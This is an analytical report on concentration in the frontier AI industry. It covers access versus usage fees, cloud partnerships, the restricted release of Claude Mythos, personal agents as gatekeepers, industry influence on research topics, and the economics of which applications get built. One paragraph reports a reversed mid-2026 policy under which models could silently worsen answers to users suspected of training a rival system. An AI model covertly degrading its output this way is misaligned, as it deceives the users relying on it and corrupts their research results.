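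Athey and Scott Morton treat the firms as identical, so their model can't show which products disappear. In an example with invented numbers, ten possible products would earn $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million a year, and each costs $2 million a year to run. Eight are profitable. If the AI developer charges every company $3 million a year for access, a product has to earn more than $5 million to be profitable, so only five are left, and the developer collects $15 million a year. The three that disappear are the smallest niches of the eight, earning $3 million, $4 million and $5 million.

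If the developer instead takes 30% of each product's revenue, all eight products stay profitable and the developer collects $15.6 million. Two fees that raise about the same amount can affect niche products very differently. Real usage fees depend on how much text the model processes, not on revenue, so they are most burdensome for products that use a model heavily for people who pay little, such as a free tutoring service.

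A government might respond by banning access fees, but the monopolist can then charge more for usage. The usage fee has a ceiling, because a firm will make its product without AI if AI costs too much. An access fee lowers that ceiling by giving firms another reason to go without. The ceiling is

m × (F/(F + φ))^(1/(σ−1)) − s

where m is the cost of making a unit without AI and s is the cost of the labour that a unit still needs with AI. Let m be 10, s be 2 and σ be 3 (again invented). With an access fee equal to F, the monopolist can charge at most 5.1 per unit. With no access fee it can charge 8.

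If wages and income stay the same, the ban in this example doubles the number of products but raises the cost of each unit from 7.1 to 10. In the model's price index, which counts variety as a benefit to customers, the two changes cancel exactly. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that capping only one fee may not help the country, but regulating both can. Someone who values variety for its own sake would still have a reason to start with the access fee.

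Frontier AI has several sellers, so an economic model with a single monopolist is closer to a worst case than to a description of the market. Athey and Scott Morton also warn that reducing suppliers' profits too much could weaken the incentive to build better AI. Most developers charge builders by usage, which in the example burdens small products less than an access fee does. An access fee is more likely to take a less obvious form, such as a minimum purchase.

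### Scarce chips and cloud partnerships

Cloud companies sometimes require that kind of minimum when chips are short. The best evidence is in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities. The staff used the agency's power to demand internal documents about three partnerships. According to public figures, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

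The cloud companies received rights to a share of the developers' revenue or profits, and the developers promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. Anthropic committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested in it by then.

In 2023, one of the cloud companies wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. These start-ups needed chips for short periods to train or adapt a model and bring a product to market, but they couldn't commit to long contracts. For a company that needs chips for a month, a one-year minimum works like an access fee. An internal document also contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of the scarce chips.

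This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing that a product never appeared. But the FTC staff didn't follow what happened to the start-ups, and they said it was unclear whether the company's capacity had changed since. Chips were scarce everywhere in 2023, so some of these start-ups would probably have had to wait even without the partnerships.

The partnerships can also limit the developers. At least one contract effectively stopped a developer from releasing a model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Moving to another cloud is also slow. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their 2019 deal. Software written for Amazon's AI chips has to be partly rewritten to run on Nvidia's. Developers can still use other suppliers, though. Anthropic has more recently agreed to rent data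 centres from xAI, a competitor.

The cloud companies also learn things that other companies can't. One of them saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue. All three run platforms where customers choose among many developers' models, including the cloud company's own, so they can see which kinds of model sell. The FTC staff did not settle how the companies use that knowledge. They could copy whatever sells, which would add duplication, or avoid uses that somebody else already serves well, which would add variety.

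Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to pay for their own generative AI as well as their partner's. One document described a partnership as a bridge until the cloud company's own model was competitive. Since all three cloud companies do develop models, the partnerships may have delayed some independent projects without ending them. They also gave OpenAI and Anthropic cheap compute, without which neither could easily have reached the frontier.

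The staff did not find that anyone had broken the law or harmed competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by a fellow commissioner, supported publishing the report but objected to its section on possible effects, which he called speculation. He advised readers to skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". His objection to the forecasts is fair, because a study of three partnerships can't support broad conclusions about the industry. But the section also quotes the document about start-ups, in which a cloud company itself described customers it couldn't serve.

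### When the supplier is also a competitor

Developers sell their models to companies they compete with. A coding start-up may run on Claude while Anthropic sells Claude Code to the same programmers. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from Vanderbilt University, argues that this gives developers an inherent conflict of interest.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut back access to Claude for Windsurf, a company that makes a coding assistant, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access, saying OpenAI had broken terms against using Claude to build a competing product. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes both cases, but ChatGPT wrote the text, so its details need some caution.

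OpenAI could manage without Claude because it has its own models, but a small company might not. The risk of losing access can stop a product even if the model's developer never withdraws it. In an invented example, a product that costs $6 million to develop and would bring in $7 million is worth making. A one in five chance that the developer withdraws access before launch cuts the expected revenue to $5.6 million, and the company does better to drop the idea. The risk is highest for products close to what the developer sells or might sell next, so it could push builders towards uses that don't interest the developer. That would reduce competition but might increase variety.

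### Who gets the newest model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to organisations it had chosen. It restricted access because the model was very good at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers as much as defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned, in a draft post it accidentally made public, that such models would let attackers far outpace defenders.

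Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a programme that gave defenders early access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws first. The launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and Apple. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

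Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations. With that many flaws for attackers to find, the security reason for limiting access is hard to dismiss.

But some of the defenders also sell security. When Fortune first reported that the model existed, shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11%, because investors feared that AI would replace their products. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, became launch partners. The other five didn't, though some may have been among the 40 or more further organisations. A start-up outside the programme had to compete with companies that were already using a model it couldn't buy. Anthropic didn't need to favour anyone for this to happen, because a programme for protecting the most widely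 used software will mostly select the large companies that make it.

The head start was also short, lasting two months until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use on 9 June. Models typically stay competitive on price and quality for only a few months, so two months is a long time in this market, but it's probably too short to keep a good product from ever appearing. Repeated head starts for the same partners would be a bigger concern.

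By July, Anthropic apparently could no longer choose its Mythos partners on its own. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the US government had to approve the partners for Mythos and for a similar OpenAI programme. The White House called participation voluntary. Government approval might stop a developer from favouring its friends, but it won't necessarily help newcomers. The government also kept its rules for reviewing frontier models secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had read the rules but most open-source developers hadn't.

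A developer can also sell a model to everyone while holding back particular skills. According to Hetzscholdt's article, Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5.2's progress, for safety reasons, in the research skills that most directly speed up frontier AI development, such as improving the design of language models. The limit may be sensible, but it mainly restricts people who want to build a competing model or a new kind of model.

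### Personal agents and default settings

Start-ups also have a harder time reaching users. Google can put Gemini on every Android phone and Microsoft can put Copilot in Word, while a start-up has to persuade each person to install its product. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) argues that regulators' current choices, including how far Google must open Android to rival AI services, will help decide whether one company dominates consumer AI.

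For an AI assistant, access to data matters as much as a place on the screen. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) distinguishes permission to read a user's data from permission to act on it. An assistant needs permission to read a person's email to learn that their flight has changed, and permission to edit their calendar to move a meeting that now clashes with it. The company that runs the email and calendar can give its own assistant both permissions and refuse them to others.

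The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks personal AI agents could become the next gatekeepers. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released agents that can shop, make bookings and send messages for their users. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) argues that these companies want one agent to replace dozens of apps and websites. If a few agents came to dominate, their owners could charge merchants high commissions and rank products by who paid. They would also influence which news people see.

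In Athey and Scott Morton's terms, a commission on each sale is a usage fee and a payment to appear at all is an access fee. If agents charged both, the access fee would probably hurt small sellers more. Makers of AI products face a further problem because the agent's owner could do the same job itself. A patient who asks a general agent about a test result may never learn that a specialised assistant exists.

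Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products. Many of them steer users towards the same company's other services, which gives both companies an advantage in distribution. But Colville accepts that the dangers are much smaller if people can easily switch agents, and consumer agents are too new for anyone to know whether switching is easy. ICLE, a US think tank sceptical of most new competition rules, describes intense rivalry among assistants and says new companies are spreading quickly by building theirs into many platforms.

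For now, the older platforms seem to have more power than agents do. Amazon sued the start-up Perplexity over Comet, an AI browser that can shop for its user, arguing that Comet put customers' data at risk. In a January 2026 newsletter, the Open Markets Institute worried that an agent's success would come to depend on connections with large platforms rather than quality. Meta shut rival assistants out of WhatsApp until European authorities intervened. Claw Times, summarising an article from Tech Policy Press, adds that a platform can avoid such trouble by never letting rivals in. A small shop, without Amazon's lawyers or customers, would have much less power to refuse an agent's terms.

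### How easily can builders get around a supplier?

AI has also made many products easier to build. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) describes how small teams can now do work that once took a large skilled staff, which lowers the cost of entering many industries. There are almost certainly more products now than there would be without frontier models. It is harder to tell how many there would be if the same models came from more suppliers or on better terms.

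Customers don't seem tied to one supplier. In a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, summarised in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, nearly 90% said their organisations used generative AI, and the vast majority of respondents used several models. The researchers also counted about 1,600 companies making AI applications. Three of the four researchers work for Charles River Associates, a consultancy that advises companies in competition cases.

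The survey's findings apply better to office workers than to builders. Someone who has both ChatGPT and Claude open can switch immediately, but a company that has built a product around one model has to test the replacement and fix whatever behaves differently. Switching is still far easier than training a model, so a developer that sharply raised its prices would probably lose many builders within months. Using several models doesn't help a builder who can't get chips or placement on phones.

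Model prices have fallen by nearly 80% in the OECD's index, which makes some small products worth building. In the example with ten products, halving the running cost to $1 million raises the number of profitable products from eight to nine. With the $3 million access fee, the number rises from five to six, so the fee still makes three products unprofitable.

Open-weight models are the strongest reply to the worry about fees, because a builder who can run one doesn't have to pay the developer. Suppose each company in the example would have to spend an extra $1 million a year to match the developer's model with an open-weight one. The developer then can't charge more than that for access, and seven products survive instead of five. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, agrees that such models make the market more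 contestable but points out that builders still need chips, clouds and a way to reach customers. Open-weight models also still trail the best closed ones.

Governments could also restrict the use of open-weight models. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on them, prompted by concern about Chinese models. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic didn't sign. If limits left builders with a weaker open-weight model that added $2 million a year to their costs instead of $1 million, the developer in the example could double its access fee, and another product would no longer be viable.

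## Do a few companies set the direction of AI research?

To test an unusual idea about AI, a researcher needs compute, suitable software and usually models trained by large companies for comparison. The researcher therefore depends on many of the same suppliers as the founder of a small company. University researchers still write most AI papers, so to set the field's direction, companies would have to influence what other researchers want to study or can afford to study.

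### How company priorities spread

Companies influence the direction of AI research most directly through hiring. In a 2023 *Science* article, presented in MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry hired 21% of North American universities' new AI PhDs in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI professors rose eightfold after 2006. When a professor leaves, the university also loses the students that professor might have trained in other methods.

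The flow of new AI PhDs into industry may since have reversed. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), Business Data Solutions' summary of Stanford's yearly survey of the field, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the new graduates took jobs in academia rather than industry. This presumably means only that academia absorbed the increase, since companies surely didn't stop hiring.

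Universities find it harder to get compute than staff. Ahmed and his co-authors reported that demand for AI chips on Canada's national research platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and that the platform could meet only about 20% of it. Cloud companies offer researchers credits for free time on their machines. Marciniak warns that these credits can draw a university towards questions that suit the company's infrastructure and away from replication and safety testing. He also cites a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, which found that large technology firms and elite universities gained ground as deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) spread, while lower-ranked universities lost ground.

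Benchmarks, the shared tests that researchers use to compare models, also favour whoever has the most compute. Across 20 benchmarks in the *Science* article, companies, alone or with universities, held the top score 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. A new method that falls short of the top score can be hard to publish, even if the leading model's score comes from years of tuning. Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, free software that academics use widely, make deep learning quick to try but help much less with other approaches.

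Companies also choose what to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 80 came without their training code and four came with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Other researchers can query a finished model, but without the code they can't easily change one step of the training and see the effect. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) describes how Google opposed publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, lost their jobs at Google in the dispute, although Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation.

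AI companies can also put conditions on access to their models. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a mid-2026 Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its models' answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. A researcher whose experiment failed because of those answers might have blamed the idea being tested. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticized it.

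### Ideas that suit the chips

Some ideas win partly because they suit the machines that researchers already have. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, gave this effect its name.

Deep learning had little success for decades, although researchers had its main training algorithm, backpropagation, by the 1960s and the type of network that later transformed image recognition by the 1980s. Ordinary processors (CPUs) suited it poorly because they work through instructions largely one after another, while a neural network needs vast numbers of multiplications that could run at the same time. Graphics chips (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and animation, happened to be good at that. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

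Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP or Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. Most mainstream research up to the mid-1980s was on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules. Hooker thinks its popularity probably depended in part on these tools.

Today's chips favour deep learning. Capsule networks, designed to recognise rotated objects better, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, which are optimised for multiplying matrices. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, the network design behind today's language models. As chips become more specialised for transformers, researchers may neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word.

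Chip makers have good reasons to avoid risk. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years. The chip is worth making only if people will use it for more than three years, so designers build for methods that are already commercially successful.

This can happen without a concentrated market, since a hundred chip buyers who all ran neural networks would give designers the same incentive. Concentration could make the problem worse, because a few companies buy most AI chips and want similar things from them. It could also help, because Google, unlike a university, can afford to design a chip for an unusual method.

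Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She also questioned how long enlarging neural networks would keep improving results. Language models have become much better in the six years since, which has weakened that doubt but not her argument about chips.

### How much of the research comes from industry?

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* describes an old division of labour between universities and companies that a few firms have begun to erase. How far they have erased it depends on whether one counts models or papers.

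Industry produced nearly all of the notable AI models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, 87 of 95, and universities produced one on their own. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 between them. Epoch AI selects the models by hand and favours those that advance the state of the art, so expensive models are likely to be over-represented. Industry's share of the ten largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to Ahmed et al., and *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reports that it reached 100% in 2023.

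Industry's share of papers is much smaller and has probably passed its peak. Ahmed and his co-authors found that 22% of papers at leading conferences had an industry author in 2000, and 38% did in 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably. The paper suggests that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. If so, the fall reflects companies publishing less of their research, which could still be growing.

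About nine in ten industry papers on natural language processing (NLP), the computer processing of language, also had an academic author. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that 27.65% of NLP papers had an industry author but only 2.68% had no academic author. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that joint papers have become more common since about 2017.

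Industry-funded papers are also more likely to be highly cited. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share acknowledging industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These shares are minimums because acknowledgements miss some funding. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded work only 2% more often than other papers did, though Gnewuch and Ruas call industry-funded research insular.

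### Has the range of topics narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues looked for AI papers among 1.84 million papers posted to a public archive up to August 2020. They sorted the AI papers into more than 500 topics using an algorithm that groups words by how often they occur together.

They measured diversity in several ways. One was the HHI, with topics in place of firms. Another multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and sums the results, so it reflects both how evenly papers are spread across topics and how different the topics are. Suppose half of all papers are about chatbots and half are about translation. If the distance between the two topics is 0.1, the measure is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the second half were instead about proving theorems with logic, at a distance of 0.9 from chatbots, the measure would be 0.45.

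Both measures of diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. A third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off at a different time. The data therefore show more clearly that diversity stopped growing than that it shrank.

Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers from 2015 onwards. Papers involving companies were less diverse than the others on every measure. Companies wrote relatively more about recommendation systems, advertising and using GPUs more efficiently, while universities wrote relatively more about medical scans, epidemics, and law and ethics.

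The difference looks less certain in a closer comparison of 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, which allowed for how much each had published. Companies had narrower research in 15 of 18 versions of the analysis, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft. These universities work closely with companies, which may have narrowed their research, but they may simply share the companies' interests.

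Those data end before ChatGPT's release. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban extracted keywords from each paper and counted them by year. The percentages here are shares of all papers at the five conferences in a given year.

| Topic | Earlier year | 2025 |
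|---|---|---|
| Language models | under 340 papers in 2022 (under 4%) | 3,720 (18.8%) |
| Diffusion models, mostly for images | 128 in 2022 (1.5%) | 2,101 (10.6%) |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) | 138 in 2017 (5.6%) | 1,202 (6.1%) |
| State space models, an alternative to transformers | 3 in 2023 (0.02%) | 42 (0.2%) |
| World models | 4 in 2023 (0.03%) | 40 (0.2%) |

Language models went from a minor topic to nearly a fifth of the field in three years. Research on them also spread beyond AI conferences. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found language model papers at 77 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. Keyword counts probably understate the shift, because a paper can rely on a language model without listing it as a keyword.

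At the same time, the number of papers without a language-model keyword almost doubled, from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,080 in 2025. In Coakley and colleagues' data, theoretical papers fell from 10% to 6% of the total over a decade, but the total rose tenfold, so the number of theoretical papers grew about sixfold. A falling share matters more if topics compete for jobs and prizes than if a few dozen people are enough to keep an idea alive.

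Some older topics shrank in absolute terms. At the main conference on language processing, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019, and research on several specialised tasks, such as working out which sense of a word a writer means, has stalled or declined. Researchers may have abandoned these tasks because language models do them well enough.

### Control, merit or fashion?

Researchers may have moved to language models because companies steered them there, because the models work better than the alternatives, or because other researchers were moving. Each explanation implies different timing for the shift.

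*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures how much vocabulary differs between scientific papers. The vocabulary of computer science papers began converging well before 2022, and the convergence has slowed slightly since 2021. This roughly matches the rise and fall of industry's presence, as one would expect if company authors and company money drove the convergence. But the surge in language-model papers came after 2022, when industry's share of authors and of acknowledged funding had already passed its peak.

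By then, companies could also influence researchers by showing what their products could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone could see how well it worked. Counts of authors and funders don't capture that kind of influence. Vocabulary measures can also mislead. In the same study, removing 105 stock phrases substantially shrank an apparent loss of diversity in the health and life sciences.

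There is a strong case that language models spread on merit. They improved quickly on tasks that researchers had worked on separately for decades. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier finding that papers from industry teams are more likely to be disruptive and to introduce record-setting models. Diffusion models spread almost as abruptly as language models, and the 2020 paper that prompted this came from Berkeley, so a method evidently doesn't need a large company behind it to take over part of the field.

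How well a method performs depends partly on how much has been spent on it. Suppose one method scores 90 on a test after $10 billion of work and another scores 70 after $10 million. The scores show which is better today, but they are weak evidence of which would be better with equal funding. Companies that put billions into language models helped make them the best method.

It is harder to tell whether researchers are following fashion. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compares two general conferences with one founded by the pioneers of deep learning. Over about a decade, the general conferences took up the topics that had set the newer one apart. This could have happened because researchers learned from evidence or because they copied their peers. Citation counts don't distinguish merit from fashion either. In Klinger and colleagues' data, papers involving companies received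 26.5 citations on average, while other papers received 13.6. Company papers still received about twice as many after an adjustment for topic, year and number of institutions, which could reflect better work or more famous names.

Several kinds of study could provide better evidence. A public computing centre with too many applicants could choose among them by lottery. Comparing the topics that winners and losers later work on would show how much access to compute changes what people study. Klinger and colleagues suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies. To test the merit of rival methods, a funder could give them equal budgets, including money for software and suitable chips. If researchers stayed with a popular method after it had lost a fair test, that would be evidence of fashion.

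Until somebody runs such tests, merit seems the best explanation for why researchers moved to language models. Company spending helps explain why language models were so far ahead by then.

### Who is trying something else?

Investors have put large sums into alternatives. World Labs, which the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li co-founded, announced $230 million in funding in 2024 for models of three-dimensional space. Liquid AI raised $250 million the same year for network designs other than the standard transformer. Yann LeCun, Meta's longtime chief AI scientist, left to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. It is developing world models, which predict how an action will change an environment so that a machine can plan ahead. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that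 learns mainly from its own experience instead of from human text.

These laboratories are the best evidence against the claim that a few companies decide what anyone can try. They also fit Acemoglu's point that people who like an alternative may pursue it even when market incentives don't favour it. But LeCun and Silver were already famous when they left, and a lesser-known researcher with the same idea could hardly have raised as much. The sums are also small by frontier standards, since OpenAI plans to spend about $1 billion a week on compute in 2026.

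The alternatives may not need that much yet, since small experiments can show whether an idea has promise. Konwinski, who wants a well-funded research commons outside the companies, thinks relative scarcity could even spur new designs. But a promising topic may still not take off. Khanbayov and Kurban defined early signs that a topic is about to surge and looked for them in data from 2022. Of the 71 topics that showed these signs, 19 had at least tripled their yearly papers by 2025. At that rate, world models and state space models, which both show the signs now, would each have roughly a one in four chance of similar growth.

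A new method can also spread to every developer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected that if the gains from pre-training ran out, more companies would reach the frontier by more varied routes. The leading companies all adopted the same new approach, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering, and they continued to use pre-training as well. The number of papers with "reasoning" as a keyword rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025.

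Another approach keeps the language models but doesn't rely on one model to do everything. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose combining thousands of existing models, many of them specialists. "Judge" models would rate each one on qualities such as accuracy or legal knowledge, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable model. A small team could then contribute an excellent model for tax law without building a rival to ChatGPT. Several of the authors work at Martian, a company that develops routers.

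The plan depends on how often the router picks the right specialist. Suppose a general model answers 85% of questions correctly, and each specialist answers 95% in its own field and 50% elsewhere. If the router finds the right specialist for a share r of the questions, the combined system gets 95r + 50(1 − r) percent right. It beats the general model only if r is above about 78%. A router can also choose the general model when it is unsure, which makes the task easier. But many specialist models are adapted from general ones, so a system with thousands of them might still depend on a few developers.

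### One goal or many?

Researchers can use different methods and still pursue the same goal, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary widely. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of AGI worsens six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people believe they want the same thing because they use the same word. Another, the goal lottery, extends Hooker's idea from methods to goals, which a field may adopt because of incentives or luck rather than merit.

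Some researchers want the field to pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals. They suggest that if it needs a single goal, that goal should be to support and benefit human beings. This goal is even vaguer than AGI, but it would require researchers to say who benefits.

One objection is that aiming for generality has served specific goals well. Translation, summarising and coding all improved when developers trained larger general models, and these improvements might have come later if the field had pursued each goal separately. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that these tasks have plenty of text to learn from, and that general models may do less for problems where data are scarce. Klinger and colleagues made a similar point about education, which has less data than advertising, and about medicine, where doctors need to understand how a system reached its answer.

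More specific goals wouldn't necessarily lead to more varied methods. A team that wants to detect crop disease and a team that wants to shorten court delays may both start from the same language model because it is the cheapest option to try.

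## Which applications get built, and which are left out?

Frontier developers decide which skills to train into a model and which products to build around it. OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated on coding and, more recently, on office work. Companies rarely publish their reasons, but the economics of the business explain much about these choices.

### What makes an application attractive

When compute is scarce, a developer earns the most by using it where profit per unit is highest. Suppose a developer has 100 units. Coding customers would pay $5 per unit and could use 70 units, office customers would pay $3 and could use 40, and a tutoring service in Yoruba would pay $1.20 and could use 5. If a unit costs $1 to run, all three are profitable, but the developer earns the most by giving 70 units to coding and 30 to office work, which leaves none for tutoring. Another 15 units would be enough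 to serve all three. Splitting the developer into five companies wouldn't help the tutoring service, because office customers would still outbid it.

The numbers are invented, but the shortage is real. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more compute than cloud companies would supply. In the first half of 2026, it had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or $1.82 of revenue per dollar spent, up from 50 cents a year earlier. These costs presumably include training, so the ratio is only a rough guide to what any one application earns.

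About 80% of that revenue came from charges based on usage, so Anthropic earns more from work that uses more tokens, as better-paid work tends to. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations to the occupations that normally do such tasks. Conversations in the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. Building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation took a fifth as many. There are big exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

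Developers also prefer tasks that a computer can check. They train models partly by having them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, while a lesson plan may need a teacher's judgement. If a computer check costs a tenth of a cent and a teacher charges $5, checking a million attempts costs $1,000 by computer and $5 million by teacher. Developers can have another model grade the lesson plans, which is much cheaper than paying teachers, but that model may miss what would confuse a pupil. Office work includes both kinds of task, since a spreadsheet formula is easy to check and a strategy memo isn't.

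Which applications get built also depends on how many customers can pay. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, and about 250 brought at least $10 million. Adapting a model to a new field costs roughly the same whether the field has many customers or few, so a field of software companies and banks is an easier choice than one of village schools.

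Coding is also attractive to AI developers because they need it themselves. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, produced 99.8% of the tokens that OpenAI's own employees generated with Codex or ChatGPT, compared with 63% at other organisations and 16.5% among individual users. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's stock market filing by the commentator Mowshowitz, concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to help build its successors. Suppose an improvement to a coding product costs $100 million and brings in $80 million from customers. A developer would normally drop it, but it is worth making if it also saves the developer $30 million on its own engineering. Few improvements to a tutoring product would save a developer money in this way.

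Ten developers would face the same incentives, and most of them would probably start with coding.

### How much AI use is coding?

Published estimates of coding's share run from about 4% to more than half. They come from different products and count different things.

Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from one week in February for the March 2026 edition of its index. The sample covered the Claude.ai website and the interface that developers use to build on Claude. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 35% of conversations on the website. Personal use made up 42%, up from 35% three months earlier, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday. Coding was also moving from the website to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

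The June edition sorted conversations by what Claude produced, in ordinary chat and in Cowork, an agent for office tasks. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, half the March figure, but the June sample leaves out Claude Code, and explanations of code are counted as explanations.

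Consumer use of ChatGPT is very different. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and a Harvard economist analysed 1.58 million messages. Practical guidance made up 28.3% of them, writing 28.1% and looking for information 21.3%. According to Gizmodo, only 4.2% concerned programming, and the share of messages related to work fell from 47% to 27% in the year to June 2025. Guidance, writing and looking for information were still the top three topics in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), though making and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages.

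Those data cover only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, warns that the data probably understate business and technical use because they leave out Codex and business accounts. They are useful for learning what a billion people do with AI, but they are a poor guide to what OpenAI finds profitable to build.

Router traffic has the opposite bias. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November. But programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones, so half of the tokens would make up only 20% to 25% of requests. The categories come from automatic labels for about 0.25% of traffic, and most of the analysis omits prompts that fitted no category.

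| Data | Unit | Coding share | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, February 2026 | conversations | 35%, with mathematical tasks | Claude Code |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | outputs | about a sixth | Claude Code |
| ChatGPT, to mid-2025 | consumer messages | 4.2% | business accounts |
| OpenRouter, November 2025 | tokens | more than 50% | direct sales and consumer apps |

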